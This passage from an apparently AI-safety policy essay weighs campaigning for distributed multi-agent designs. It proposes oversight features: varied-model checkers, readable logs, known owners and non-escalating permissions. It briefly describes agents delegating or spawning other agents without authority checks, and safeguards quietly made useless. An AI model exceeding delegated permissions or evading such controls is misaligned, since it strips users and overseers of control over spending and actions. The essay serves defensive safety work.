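Suppose a successful campaign would cut the risk by 3 points if distributed designs are safer, and raise it by 3 points if they are more dangerous. For an advocate who is 90% confident that they are safer, success would cut the risk by 2.4 points on average (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3), so the campaign needs a 4.2% chance of success to offset the 0.1 points of added risk. At 60% confidence, the average benefit falls to 0.6 points and the required chance rises to 17%. Below about 52% confidence, even certain success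 would not offset the added risk.

The decision therefore depends most on whether distributed designs are safer, which existing experiments don't settle. Breaking even also isn't enough to justify the campaign, because the same money might reduce risk more elsewhere. With a 5% chance of success and the original figures, for example, the campaign would cut risk by an average of 0.05 points (0.05 × 3 − 0.1).

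### Steering the kind of distribution

Companies are building teams of agents without encouragement from safety advocates. Advocates could therefore try to influence what those teams are like rather than how many there are. In Sandbrink et al.'s terms, this means promoting a safety technology, which makes an existing technology less harmful, rather than a substitute, which replaces it.

Several people who disagree about agents in general could support this. It would fit Anderson's advice on monitors and Hammond and colleagues' advice to identify agents and test them together. The critic of language agents who wanted to support only those with readable steps also cared more about the kind of agent than the number.

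*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes problems that suggest what to ask for.

| Feature | Problem it addresses | What an advocate could request |
|---|---|---|
| Varied models | Agents with the same base model, training history or prompt share blind spots | An accurate checker that makes different mistakes from the main model |
| Readable channels | No single record explains what happened | One log from which an outsider can reconstruct a decision |
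| Known owners | Agents assume that someone has approved the requests they receive | Proof of who authorised each request |
| Limited permissions | Agents ask other agents to act, or create new ones, without a fresh check of their authority | Limits that an agent can't raise when it delegates work |

For example, a user might authorise an assistant to spend $500 on a hotel. The assistant asks a booking agent to find a room, and the booking agent mistakenly tells a payment agent to pay $5,000. If the payment agent checks only that the request came from a known booking agent, it pays. If the request must include the user's original authorisation, the payment agent can see the $500 limit and refuse. This check would work whether the larger figure came from a misread price or from fraud.

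These features can conflict with one another or with performance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists free-form text among the hazards because agents have to interpret what they receive. A message that a person can read easily may still be ambiguous to another agent. Developers could put amounts, dates and permissions in fixed fields and use ordinary language for the explanation. Using a different model as a checker may also mean using a weaker one, so advocates should ask for a checker that catches more errors in practice rather than for variety itself.

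One objection is that safeguards may protect an agent's owner while leaving others exposed. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large cars, which protect their passengers but put people in smaller cars at greater risk. Similarly, a spending limit protects the user who sets it but not someone the agent defames. Advocates would need to test whether a safeguard also reduces harm to strangers.

Companies might also install a safeguard and then make it useless. In the 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg writes that resentment within the military delayed the locks for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A company could similarly keep a log that nobody reads or give every agent the maximum permissions. Advocates who negotiate for these features should therefore also ask for the right to test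 them, for example by checking that a request beyond an agent's permissions fails.

People who expect a single dominant agent object that improving agent teams would not make that agent safe. But most of these features would also be useful with one agent, which could have a known owner, strict permissions, a log of its actions and a checker that runs on another model. Advocates could promote all four without first settling whether future AI will be distributed.
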